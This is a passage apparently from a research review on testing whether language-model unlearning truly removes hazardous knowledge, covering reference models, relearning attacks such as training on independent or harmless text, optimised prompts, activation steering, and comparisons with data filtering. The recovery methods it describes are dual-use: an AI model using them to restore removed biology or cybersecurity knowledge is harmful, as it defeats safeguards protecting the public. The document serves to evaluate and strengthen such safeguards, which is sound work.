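F and R are the unlearned model's accuracies on the forget and retain sets, and F* and R* are those of the reference. Among the 170 models that still did well on the retain set, a lower forget score generally meant a closer match to the reference. Among the 64 that had lost much of their general ability, the relationship reversed, and those with the lowest forget scores were the furthest from the reference. Ranking the methods only by how low they pushed the forget score would have put some of the most damaging ones first.

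Models with scores closer to the reference also weren't necessarily more like it internally. Of the 170 healthier models, 132 had scores closer to the reference than the original model's, but 159 had internal activations further from it. The researchers also found signs of suppressed knowledge when they changed the order of the answer options. After the reordering, the unlearned models got 25% right on science questions they seemed to have forgotten, compared with 6% for the reference.

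Before judging an unlearned model, they require the original model to score at least 15 points higher than the reference model on the forget set, since otherwise there is too little knowledge for unlearning to remove. This check applies to any test of removal. On WMDP's robust subset, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model is only about 9 points ahead of the filtered ones. With 868 questions, that gap is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But such a small gap makes it hard to tell a method that removes half of the knowledge from one that removes all of it.

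In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) use a group of retrained models as the reference instead of a single one. They trained ten image classifiers without one class of pictures and measured how similar the models' internal representations were, on a scale from 0 to 1. A further retrained model, kept aside as a check, had an average similarity of 0.80 to the ten on pictures of the missing class. A model unlearned with the SCRUB method had a similarity of only 0.52 to the retrained models, lower than the original model's 0.58, even though its accuracy of 0% on the missing class and 99% on the others suggested that unlearning had succeeded.

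Comparing an unlearned model with a group of retrained models deals with much of the problem of chance, because researchers can check whether the unlearned model falls outside the group's normal spread. Yong and colleagues conclude only that a model outside the spread differs detectably from a retrained one, since a model inside it may still hold the information. The approach would take a great deal of computation for language models, and the evidence so far comes from image classifiers.

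### Doing without retraining

One full training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 specialised chips, and the contract for all of the project's pretraining cost $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. These models are small by current standards, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls retraining "computationally infeasible" for modern language models. A developer could afford to retrain in some cases, but hardly for every method and forbidden subject.

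The filtered models also can't show how a much stronger model would score if it had never seen the material. Given how well Llama 3.3 70B did from the answer options alone, a highly capable model without the hazardous facts could plausibly score well above 40%. Comparing its score with the *Deep Ignorance* figure would then make general ability look like retained hazardous knowledge.

Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining is often impractical. They recommend using the strongest reasonable substitute and stating what it is and how it was trained. The cheapest good option is to work with models that already have a counterpart trained without the material. O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can apply an unlearning method to an unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one. The drawback is that the findings apply to models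 with modest abilities.

*Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect traces of the forget set without a retrained model. The method splits the forget set at random into two halves and measures the statistical dependence between the model's activations on each. Training on a set of examples ties the model's responses to them together, so the dependence should be stronger for examples the model has learned from. The researchers compare the result with the results for a set the model certainly trained on and a set it certainly didn't.

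The method was tested on image classifiers whose training data was known. It was almost always right in some settings but had poor accuracy in others, especially with small sets of examples. It is also designed for small, random samples of the training data. Like membership inference, it tests for the influence of those particular examples, not for the facts they contain.

For some purposes, a model older than the benchmark can serve as a ready-made substitute. Llama 3.3, which O'Brien and colleagues used to check for memorisation, was not trained on WMDP's questions, but it was trained on the underlying biology, which was in the scientific literature long before the benchmark was written. When the facts are invented, like those about the fictitious authors in TOFU, the questions and the subject matter are both new, so an older model such as Phi-1.5 can't have known either.

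If the test uses randomly generated facts, researchers know the correct reference score in advance. For example, if they invent people and draw their birthdays at random, general knowledge doesn't help a model choose among four dates. A model that never saw the birthdays will score 25% on average, so researchers don't have to train one to find out. The facts have to be truly random, and the wrong options have to come from the same process as the right ones, or the questions will again contain clues to the answers.

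Even when nobody could guess the facts being tested, a loose scoring rule can give credit to a model that never saw them. Khan and colleagues trained one set of models on 97 invented biographies and another on only 60 of them, then asked both about the 37 that the second set had never seen. The first set named the right person 62% of the time, and the second set never did. When the researchers instead scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct one, the first set scored 45% and the second still scored 28%, because all of the biographies used similar wording.

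The main weakness of invented facts is that they enter a model through brief fine-tuning, while hazardous knowledge comes from many overlapping texts in pretraining. Khan and colleagues chose fine-tuned knowledge to be able to train a matching reference model, but they note that other researchers consider this a pitfall. A method that removes a recently added birthday may be much less effective at removing biology that appeared in thousands of pretraining papers.

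## Whether removed facts return after training on other facts

A model's test score, even compared with that of a never-trained model, shows only how the model answers now. In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model further and check whether the removed knowledge returns. If it does, the extra training may have restored knowledge that was only suppressed, or it may have taught the model the answers. A useful test has to rule out the second possibility.

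Training a model on the forget set itself doesn't show whether the knowledge was still there after unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied a form of gradient ascent at four strengths to the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and one round of training on the whole forget set brought it back to about 77%. The model may have kept the knowledge all along, or it may have learned it again from the forget set.

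### Two groups of facts

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by training on some of the removed facts and testing on others. Suppose a developer has applied unlearning to several hundred dates from twentieth-century history. The tester randomly divides them into two groups, T and V. T contains the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, and V contains the year the arcade game Pac-Man came out. The tester trains the unlearned model on T and then asks it about V. Learning the first date doesn't help with the second, so a model that had lost both could only guess when Pac-Man came out. If the model gets most of V right, those dates must still have been in its weights.

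Training a model on one set of unlearned facts (T) can bring back another set (V) because the developer applied the same unlearning to both. If the unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, training that weakens the suppression makes all of those facts accessible again. Earlier relearning tests had to limit the training because more of it could teach the model the answers. When the facts in T don't reveal those in V, the tester can train the model for longer.

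Deeb and Roger prepared four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the twentieth century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | General test questions, sorted into ten categories that share little | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP biology and cybersecurity, without skill questions and near-duplicates | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and years of birth | Fine-tuning |

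The third dataset shows that independent facts are hard to find in a hazardous subject. The filter kept only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, though it dropped most of the others by mistake.

In every dataset, each group has 157 questions. Four groups (628 questions) serve as T and one as V, and the researchers averaged two runs with different choices of V. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and three unlearning methods: RMU; gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; and training the model on every wrong option. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They wrote the facts as plain sentences for unlearning but as multiple-choice questions for the later training and testing, so that a method could not pass by hiding the facts in only one format.

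The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

The original model gets the same extra training because practice with the questions can help any model.

For the three datasets of pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Weak unlearning doesn't explain this, because the dates still came back when the researchers strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%. Most of the lost accuracy on WMDP-Deduped also returned in the unlearned Zephyr-7B that RMU's inventors had published.

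### Reading the recovery rate

The ratio doesn't subtract chance. A model that knows nothing about V still gets about 25% of the questions right, so its recovery rate is well above zero. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, repeated the test and give 65.6% as the original accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WMDP-Deduped. With that figure in the denominator, a completely ignorant model would have a recovery rate of 38%. Subtracting chance from both parts of the ratio turns a rate of 88% into

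(0.88 × 0.656 − 0.25) / (0.656 − 0.25) ≈ 0.81

The main result therefore survives the correction, with about four fifths of the knowledge returning instead of nearly nine tenths.

The correction matters much more for the birthdays. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Even these low rates overstate how many birthdays came back. Guo and colleagues report an original accuracy of 99.3% on this dataset, so a rate of 35% corresponds to a score of about 35%, only ten points above chance.

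A control experiment lowers the estimate further. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the birthdays, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its best score was 31.2% (49 of 157 questions), which blind guessing can produce on a set of this size, especially if the tester keeps the best of several attempts. An unlearned model that scores just under 35% is thus at most about four points ahead of a model with no knowledge of the birthdays, too small a gap to distinguish from luck.

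The control also confirms that training on T teaches the model little about V when the facts are random. The researchers couldn't run this control for the other three datasets because Llama-3-8B had already learned history, general knowledge and biology in pretraining.

They checked that the test can find knowledge that is certainly present. They trained only half of a model's layers on the birthdays until it got 98% right. Then they applied unlearning to the other half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays stayed intact. The model also had to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, which forced it to hide particular facts instead of avoiding the whole subject. Its accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Training on T raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays back to 83%.

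### Harmless text that brings answers back

The training material doesn't have to come from the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied "benign relearning", which means training an unlearned model on text that doesn't contain the answers.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter books and discussions of them, then applied unlearning. Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily". They then trained it on excerpts without any sentences containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger", a name the excerpts can't have supplied. After light unlearning, this approach recovered the missing name in more than 70% of cases. Stronger unlearning made recovery harder.

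A simpler experiment suggests why it works. The researchers trained the same kind of model on lists of common first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. When they next trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model began to add "Mark" again. The pair returned in every trial if the original lists had repeated it seven times, but never if they had contained it only once. Unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the link between them, so training that made "Anthony" more likely also brought back "Mark".

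How often the pair returned depended heavily on the training text. Lists ending in "Anthony" restored it every time, lists of women's names in 20% of trials, and gibberish in 9%. Training on gibberish can therefore weaken the suppression slightly, but training on related text weakens it much more.

Hu and colleagues also tried this on WMDP, training Zephyr-7B on general public information about the same topics as some of the questions. A separate model rated the written answers from 1 to 10. The average was 5.92 for the original model, 1 after unlearning with NPO, and 5.08 after the extra training. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with names. The researchers made sure that the training text contained no direct answers, but text on the same subject can still help a model work an answer out, and the ratings measured relevance more than correctness. The result also depended on the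 unlearning method and the question format. After RMU, the extra training restored multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions.

### Whether a test can teach what it is meant to find

Feng and colleagues argue that many relearning tests add new information to the model and so can't show what was there before. Their main example is the TOFU experiment described earlier, in which Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, got better at held-back questions after training on 100, 200 or 500 questions about other fictitious authors. A tester who saw the same gain in an unlearned model would probably have called it recovered knowledge.

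The control rules out this objection for Deeb and Roger's birthdays dataset, but the objection is stronger for WMDP-Deduped. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full WMDP biology test, and a model could learn to prefer long options from the 628 questions in T. That preference isn't enough to explain the main result, because in Guo and colleagues' repetition the score after RMU rose from 29.9% to 64.9%, almost exactly the original level. But it could explain a rise to 40% or 45% on these questions, so a rise of that size is poor evidence that the model retained the facts.

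Feng and colleagues make a similar case about prompts. Their estimate that a computer-optimised prompt could hold the answers to WMDP biology comes from two short calculations:

answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

prompt: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The test has just under 1,300 four-option questions, and picking one option takes 2 bits. With the prompt, the unlearned model answered about 55% correctly. The prompt has 100 tokens, each drawn from about 32,000 possibilities.

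The prompt had room for the answers, but this doesn't show that it contained them. At 2 bits each, the fewer than ten questions used for tuning could supply less than 20 bits of information about the correct answers, and the search had no access to the rest of the answer key. The search also tried to make the unlearned model's internal states resemble those of the original model, which knew the answers, but it compared them only on the tuning questions.

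A prompt could more plausibly help a model that lacks the knowledge by giving it a short rule, such as "Choose the longest option", which takes very few bits. A prompt's capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much it can help, because a long prompt may contain nothing about the answers, while a few bits may raise the score by 20 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues derive two principles from these problems. The first, "minimal information injection", is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. The second, "downstream task awareness", is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including written answers, because letter scores alone can suggest that knowledge has returned when written answers don't show it. They also propose an injection budget, in which researchers measure the information that an attack adds and hold every attacker to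 a fixed limit. They admit that their measures of information, such as counting bits, are rough.

A budget in bits would suit the test with T and V poorly. Under such a budget, 628 facts would count as a very large amount of information, although they contain nothing about V, and the rule about long options would count as almost none. The test depends on how much the added information reveals about the answers, which Deeb and Roger control by choosing independent facts instead of limiting the amount of training.

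### Six unlearned models and arithmetic

Training on unrelated material also avoids teaching the model the answers. In 2026, one researcher took six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method for unlearning WMDP biology, and trained them on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Before unlearning, the model scores 73.2% on WMDP biology. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions each version answered correctly before and after the arithmetic training.

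| Unlearning method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

The RMU result is very strong evidence that the model retained the facts. After training on arithmetic problems, which contain no biology, the model regained 41 of the 45 points it had lost, even though its general ability fell slightly. No known shortcut gets a model to 69.5% on this test.

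The biology gain in the model treated with gradient difference doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge the model had kept. Before the arithmetic training, it scored 24.9% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, so it could not answer questions on any subject. The training repaired this general damage, raising its score by 30 points on MMLU and 28 on biology. The biology knowledge may have been in the weights throughout, but the repaired model could also have gained points by using ordinary science and clues in the answer options.

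The smaller recoveries, to 40.4%, 44.3% and 49.3%, could also come from models merely becoming better at multiple choice again. Larger models score 50–55% on these questions from the options alone, and the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without the hazardous material score about 40%. NPO-ILU left its model writing incoherent text, so a change in which answer letters it prefers is even harder to interpret.

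The same researcher read some of the models' explanations to see whether correct answers came from knowledge. This small check mostly covered a separate attack, which altered the models' internal activations without training. The attack raised RMU's score from 28.0% to 53.9% and ILU-RMU's from 34.3% to 57.9%. Among answers that changed from wrong to right, the explanation supported the answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU.

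Multiple-choice scores overstate how much usable knowledge returns, though by less than the figure of 40% suggests. Even among answers that were correct both before and after the attack, the explanation supported only 63% for RMU and 60% for ILU-RMU. Unlearning had clearly damaged the models' ability to explain answers that never changed. The gap specific to the newly correct answers is therefore 23 points for RMU and 13 for ILU-RMU. A smaller check after the arithmetic training showed a similar pattern, but the researcher knew which model had written each answer.

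### Methods that resist the test

Since 2025, several teams have designed unlearning methods that are much more resistant to training on T. The table compares two of them with RMU under the same test. The first four rows come from Guo and colleagues, who used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last two come from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* by Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), who used Llama-3.1-8B.

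| Data | Method | Original | After unlearning | After training on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Deduped | RMU | 65.6% | 29.9% | 64.9% |
| WMDP-Deduped | KUnBR | 65.6% | 29.2% | 38.8% |
| Years | RMU | 63.2% | 24.2% | 68.3% |
| Years | KUnBR | 63.2% | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity (deduplicated) | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| WMDP cybersecurity (deduplicated) | MCU, combined | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

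RMU fails as badly in these newer experiments as it did in 2024. On the Years dataset, its score ends up higher than the original score, presumably because practice with the questions helped.

Guo and colleagues attribute the return of removed facts to "cover layers", a few layers that unlearning changes so that they hide knowledge still held in other layers. Their method, KUnBR, puts blocks of layers from the unlearned model back into the original model and repeats the unlearning on those blocks alone. The surrounding layers stay fixed, so they can't start hiding the knowledge instead. With KUnBR, accuracy on WMDP-Deduped still rises to 38.8%, but clues in the answer options could explain a rise that small.

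Recovery here is the score after training on T minus the score before, so a method that removed nothing would have a recovery close to zero and could look successful. On the birthdays, NPO went from 71.3% to 78.3% and KUnBR from 36.9% to 43.9%. Both count as a recovery of 7 points, although NPO had removed little before the training.

Xiao and colleagues look for the cause in the geometry of the model's activations. These vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Existing methods mostly change the few dominant directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along direction k that retraining reverses is about

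1 − e^(−cσₖ²t)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, t is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. Changes along dominant directions disappear quickly, and those along minor directions slowly. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), concentrates on the minor ones. By itself it hardly improved RMU, whose score after training on T fell from 54.6% to 53.9%. The good result in the table comes from combining it with two other techniques.

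A score of 31.6% on a set of fewer than 157 questions is consistent with blind guessing. But the theory behind the method describes changes that are slow to reverse, not the removal of knowledge. In its formula, even the minor directions recover with enough training. Xiao and colleagues reply that the training signals along these directions tend to cancel out, so an attacker could not restore them reliably.

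In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) used facts that are very hard to guess. They wrote 100 open questions on five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars (fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland). They asked each question in many wordings and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model never answered correctly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 76% of the questions correctly at first. Their method, JensUn, reduced this to 0% by training the model to reply "No idea".

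They then trained the model on the questions about two topics and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It got 3 right after a short round of training and 9 after five times as much. The original model would have got about 46 right if its 76% accuracy held on these topics. When they trained a model on half of the 20 Salem questions, it got one of the other ten right. These recoveries are very small, and blind guessing rarely gives the right answer to open questions about names and dates.

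Singh and colleagues didn't report the same split by topic for other methods, but they compared several of them after training the models on harmless material. The table shows the percentage of the facts targeted for removal that each model contained.

| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated general knowledge | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
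| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, twice as much unlearning | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The two rows for JensUn differ in the amount of unlearning. After the standard amount, all the facts appeared to be gone, but 23% came back after training on questions about neighbouring topics, so at least that much had still been in the weights. With twice as much unlearning, the same training recovered almost nothing, which could mean that the facts were gone or that the suppression was stronger. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a follow-up on the same model, reports that an improved version, JensUn++, also resisted benign relearning when the researchers removed several topics one after another.

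### When nothing comes back

If training on independent facts brings back the removed ones, that is strong evidence that the model retained them, but if it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that they were removed. Deeb and Roger's formal criterion judges an unlearning method by the accuracy that the best possible attack would achieve on V. The attack used in an actual experiment may be weaker, so its result is only a lower limit on what the weights contain.

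The test also assumes that one mechanism hides many facts. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on T would bring back the facts in T and leave those in V hidden. The experiment with deliberately hidden birthdays is some evidence against this possibility, but Deeb and Roger doubt how far it applies to suppression that arises naturally. A method such as JensUn, which trains the model to give a fixed reply to particular questions, could plausibly hide facts separately in this way.

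An attack may also be too weak to recover knowledge that is still in the model. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method meant to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. They had to search through many more training settings than usual before the treated model scored as well on V as the original did after the same training. With a smaller search, they might have wrongly concluded that RepNoise had worked.

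Xu and colleagues found that some of their models collapsed after repeated unlearning and did badly on everything. Further training restored the knowledge in these models, but special prompts, worked examples and rounding the weights to lower precision did not. They also found one case of targeted forgetting that training did not reverse, which they call only "seemingly irreversible".

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

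The birthdays dataset has the best control, and it is the one on which unlearning seemed to work. Deeb and Roger suspect that unlearning seemed to work there because the model learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially and so be easy to undo. That would confirm the worry that invented facts are a poor stand-in for hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

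Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared unlearning of facts the models already knew with unlearning of facts added by fine-tuning. They tested two models that process both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, and fine-tuned the models on the invented items. With identical unlearning settings, accuracy on the invented items collapsed during the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly.

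They also give a theoretical reason. A perfect solution exists for a fine-tuned fact, because restoring the weights the model had before fine-tuning removes the fact without losing any other knowledge. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier state. Under the assumptions of their proof, removing it always makes the model lose some of what it should keep.

Their experiment measures how fast the answers disappear, not whether the facts leave the weights. The evidence on whether they leave conflicts. When Guo and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the birthdays, the Llama model's score fell to 23.5%, but training on T brought it back to 87.2%. After retraining, the score was 80.2% for gradient difference and 73.8% for training on wrong answers, far above what Deeb and Roger found for the same two methods. Weaker unlearning explains part of the disagreement, since both scores were already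 above 60% before retraining, but it can't explain the result for gradient ascent.

Deeb and Roger's own result has also changed. An early version of their dataset accidentally gave some names more than one birthday, and with that version the birthdays did come back. Deeb and Roger corrected the data after a reviewer asked about duplicate names, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and training on wrong answers disappeared. A finding that depends on a few repeated names is weak evidence for a general claim about fine-tuned facts.

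The model learned the answers to Singh and colleagues' historical questions in pretraining, which avoids part of the problem. But Singh and colleagues deliberately chose obscure facts. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave each token of the correct answers a typical probability of about 17%, compared with about 59% for questions about celebrities. Facts learned this weakly may be easier to remove than widely documented biology.

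## How quickly knowledge returns compared with a model that never had it

Training on some removed facts and testing on others works only if the facts don't reveal one another, and few facts in hazardous subjects are that independent. An older kind of relearning test doesn't need independent facts. Researchers train the unlearned model on the forbidden subject itself and measure its relearning time, which is the number of training steps or tokens of text it needs to get back to the original model's level. A model that recovers after very little text presumably still had most of the knowledge.

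Deeb and Roger pointed out the flaw in this measure in 2024. If an unlearned model regains its biology score after training on 50 million tokens, researchers can't tell whether it recalled the knowledge or learned it anew, because nobody knows how much text a model that never had the knowledge would have needed.

An unlearned model that regains hazardous knowledge after about 50 million tokens of training can be compared with a model of the same design that never had that knowledge. If the second model also needs about 50 million tokens, the unlearned model's recovery is no evidence that it retained the knowledge. If the second model needs 500 million, the unlearned model had a large head start, most likely because knowledge remained in its weights.

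### Two models with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that two models can behave almost identically and still relearn at very different speeds. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a never-trained model of the same design on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the never-trained model's outputs in both languages. The measure of success was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

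D = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the probability that the never-trained model gives to x as the next token, and q(x) is the probability that the copying model gives to it. D is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and the training brought it close to zero.

The bilingual model had now lost its Korean about as completely as possible, judging by its outputs. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the model that had never been trained on Korean before.

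They also trained a third model to copy the same outputs, starting from random weights. It learned Korean at about the same speed as the never-trained model, so the copying hadn't made Korean easier to learn. The bilingual model's advantage must have come from its original weights. The researchers got the same result with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

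This is very good evidence that relearning speed can reveal something that a model's answers don't. But Korean and multiplication are broad skills. The bilingual model may have kept a general ability to process Korean, and that kind of head start doesn't show which facts, if any, survived.

### Further training of the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues made the comparison with hazardous subject matter and much larger models. They trained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on the scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model throughout this training, which ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards applied after pretraining, though they warn that such attacks are hard to compare across papers.

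The filtered models' resistance has limits, since they can still learn the subject from the papers. The experiment tested that resistance for only 10,000 steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that somebody with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering at modest cost.

In a second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the biology papers with WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models treated with circuit breaking quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

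The second experiment is cleaner evidence of retention because its training text lacked the answers, so a model that never had the knowledge shouldn't improve at all. When the text contains the answers, every model can learn them, and a tester has to judge from the difference in speed. The filtered models didn't improve, which shows that the articles neither taught the relevant biology nor made models better at choosing between options. The biology that returned in the circuit-breaking models must therefore have been in their weights already. The arithmetic experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct followed the same logic, but it had no version of that model without the biology as a control.

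Some of the recovery may have come from better guessing, because circuit breaking had lowered multiple-choice scores slightly below those of the filtered models. Only recovery above the filtered models' level is evidence that circuit breaking left the knowledge in place.

Filtered models can also show that an attack's success is misleading. O'Brien and colleagues used some held-out questions to tune a disturbance to the models' internal activations so that the models would answer correctly. It was surprisingly effective on the filtered models in multiple choice but not in cloze scoring, and the researchers suspect it brought out general tricks for choosing between options. A tester who had only an unlearned model might have mistaken the same improvement for recovered knowledge.

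### The cost of undoing different removal methods

Three other studies compare relearning after unlearning with relearning after filtering, using harmless or less sensitive subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports the amounts of text most directly. It measures how much biology text each of its 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models had to train on before it could predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. For scale, about 137 million of the dataset's 3.7 billion tokens (3.7%) were biology.

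| Removal method | Biology text needed | As a share of the biology in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | 9% |
| Weak filter (biology articles) | 85 million tokens | 62% |
| Strong filter (biology and related subjects) | 92 million tokens | 67% |
| Deleting weights reserved for biology | 92 million tokens | 67% |

The filtered models needed well over half the amount of biology text in the whole dataset, so they seem to have learned the subject almost from scratch. The RMU model needed less than a tenth of the dataset's amount. Deleting the weights reserved for biology was as hard to undo as the strong filter.

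*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a similar experiment with medicine, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. It compares RMU with three kinds of filtering. Document filtering drops whole texts. Loss masking lets the model read medical words but doesn't train it to predict them. Token removal replaces those words with a placeholder. For the largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, while loss masking took 3 times as much and token removal 13 times as much.

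The same unlearned model therefore has a small head start or a very large one, depending on which filtered model it is compared with. Document filtering can leave medical passages in texts that are mostly about something else, so a model trained on the remaining documents may have learned some medicine and relearned the rest quickly. Token removal gives a stricter comparison, but a model trained that way also has to learn ordinary medical vocabulary, which an ideally unlearned model might keep. A reported head start means little unless the researchers also say how thoroughly they filtered the comparison model's training data.

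The RMU model began with a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, but its loss dropped almost as soon as further training began. A model's initial loss on a subject is thus a poor guide to how long relearning will take. The paper's figure of a 7,000-fold slowdown from token filtering means that an ordinary model needs only one seven-thousandth of the pretraining to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. Because this figure is based on loss, it doesn't measure how long relearning takes.

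Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, turned the measurement around. They gave every model the same small amount of further training and measured how much it regained. Their method adds a separate module to the model for each sensitive subject, and deleting the module is meant to remove the subject. In the main experiment, the models had 800 million parameters and the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The researchers expressed each result as a compute ratio:

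compute ratio = (steps the all-data model took to reach this model's loss) / (steps the all-data model took to reach its own final loss)

The all-data model is an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.5 means the tested model predicts text on the subject as well as the all-data model did halfway through its training.

The further training used only a little over 1% as much text on each subject as the all-data model had seen. It brought a model unlearned with a method called MaxEnt close to the all-data model's level, while the filtered models and those with deleted modules regained much less. MaxEnt, much like Sun and colleagues' method, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over possible answers. This result therefore strengthens the suspicion that a model can spread its probability evenly and still have the knowledge.

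Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the removed subject. Deleting the module matched filtering at every size. The larger models regained less relative to an all-data model of the same size, although they were still better at virology in absolute terms. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

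### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Results from their third model led Lee and colleagues to try to make removal last by training a model with random weights to copy an unlearned one. The copy should pick up the unlearned model's behaviour but not the knowledge hidden in its weights. This copying is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The researchers tested it on models unlearned with MaxEnt, RMU and gradient difference. The copies relearned the removed subject much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

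Training a copy from random weights is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged version of the unlearned model:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0, the weights stay as they were. With α = 1 and β = 1, nothing of the old model is left. To judge the values in between, the researchers used the unlearned and the filtered model as the two ends of a scale:

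robustness = (P_copy − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is a model's performance on the removed subject after relearning. A result of 0 means the copy regains as much as the unlearned model, and 1 means it regains as little as the filtered model. At its strongest setting, the method matched filtering with 60–80% of the computation.

The evidence on hazardous subjects is weaker. On WMDP, the researchers used Gemma-2-2B, an off-the-shelf model with about 2 billion parameters. The method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of text they used for the copying. They also had no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material, so they couldn't measure how close the result came to a model that never had the knowledge.

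### Other reasons for slow relearning

A model may relearn slowly because it lacks the background to understand the new text. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed many ordinary medical papers, so their filtered models may have had to learn some basic science before they could understand the specialised facts. If so, an unlearned model that had kept the basic science would relearn faster than the filtered models, even if it had lost every hazardous fact.

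The size of this effect seems to vary. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, removing related subjects as well as biology increased the training needed to relearn the removed knowledge by only about 8%. In the medical experiment, undoing token removal took over four times as much text as undoing loss masking. One plausible reason is that loss masking had let the model become familiar with medical words. Missing background could therefore explain a moderate difference in speed, but it is a less convincing explanation for the sevenfold difference between RMU and the strong filter.

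Slow relearning may also mean that a model is worse at everything. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the model with deleted biology weights predicted general text slightly less well than the filtered models did. To check whether this mattered, the researchers also trained filtered models on biology from an earlier point in pretraining, when they were equally weak on general text. In the later stages of relearning, the model with deleted weights resisted no better than the earlier version of the model with the weak filter. Its small advantage over the weak filter may therefore come from being a weaker model overall, though its large advantage over RMU is harder to explain that way.

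False beliefs may have a similar effect. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed papers with false contents into the training data, the models seemed slightly slower to learn the real biology. The effect was too small to make the method useful, but it suggests that models that have seen the same amount of true material can still relearn it at different speeds.

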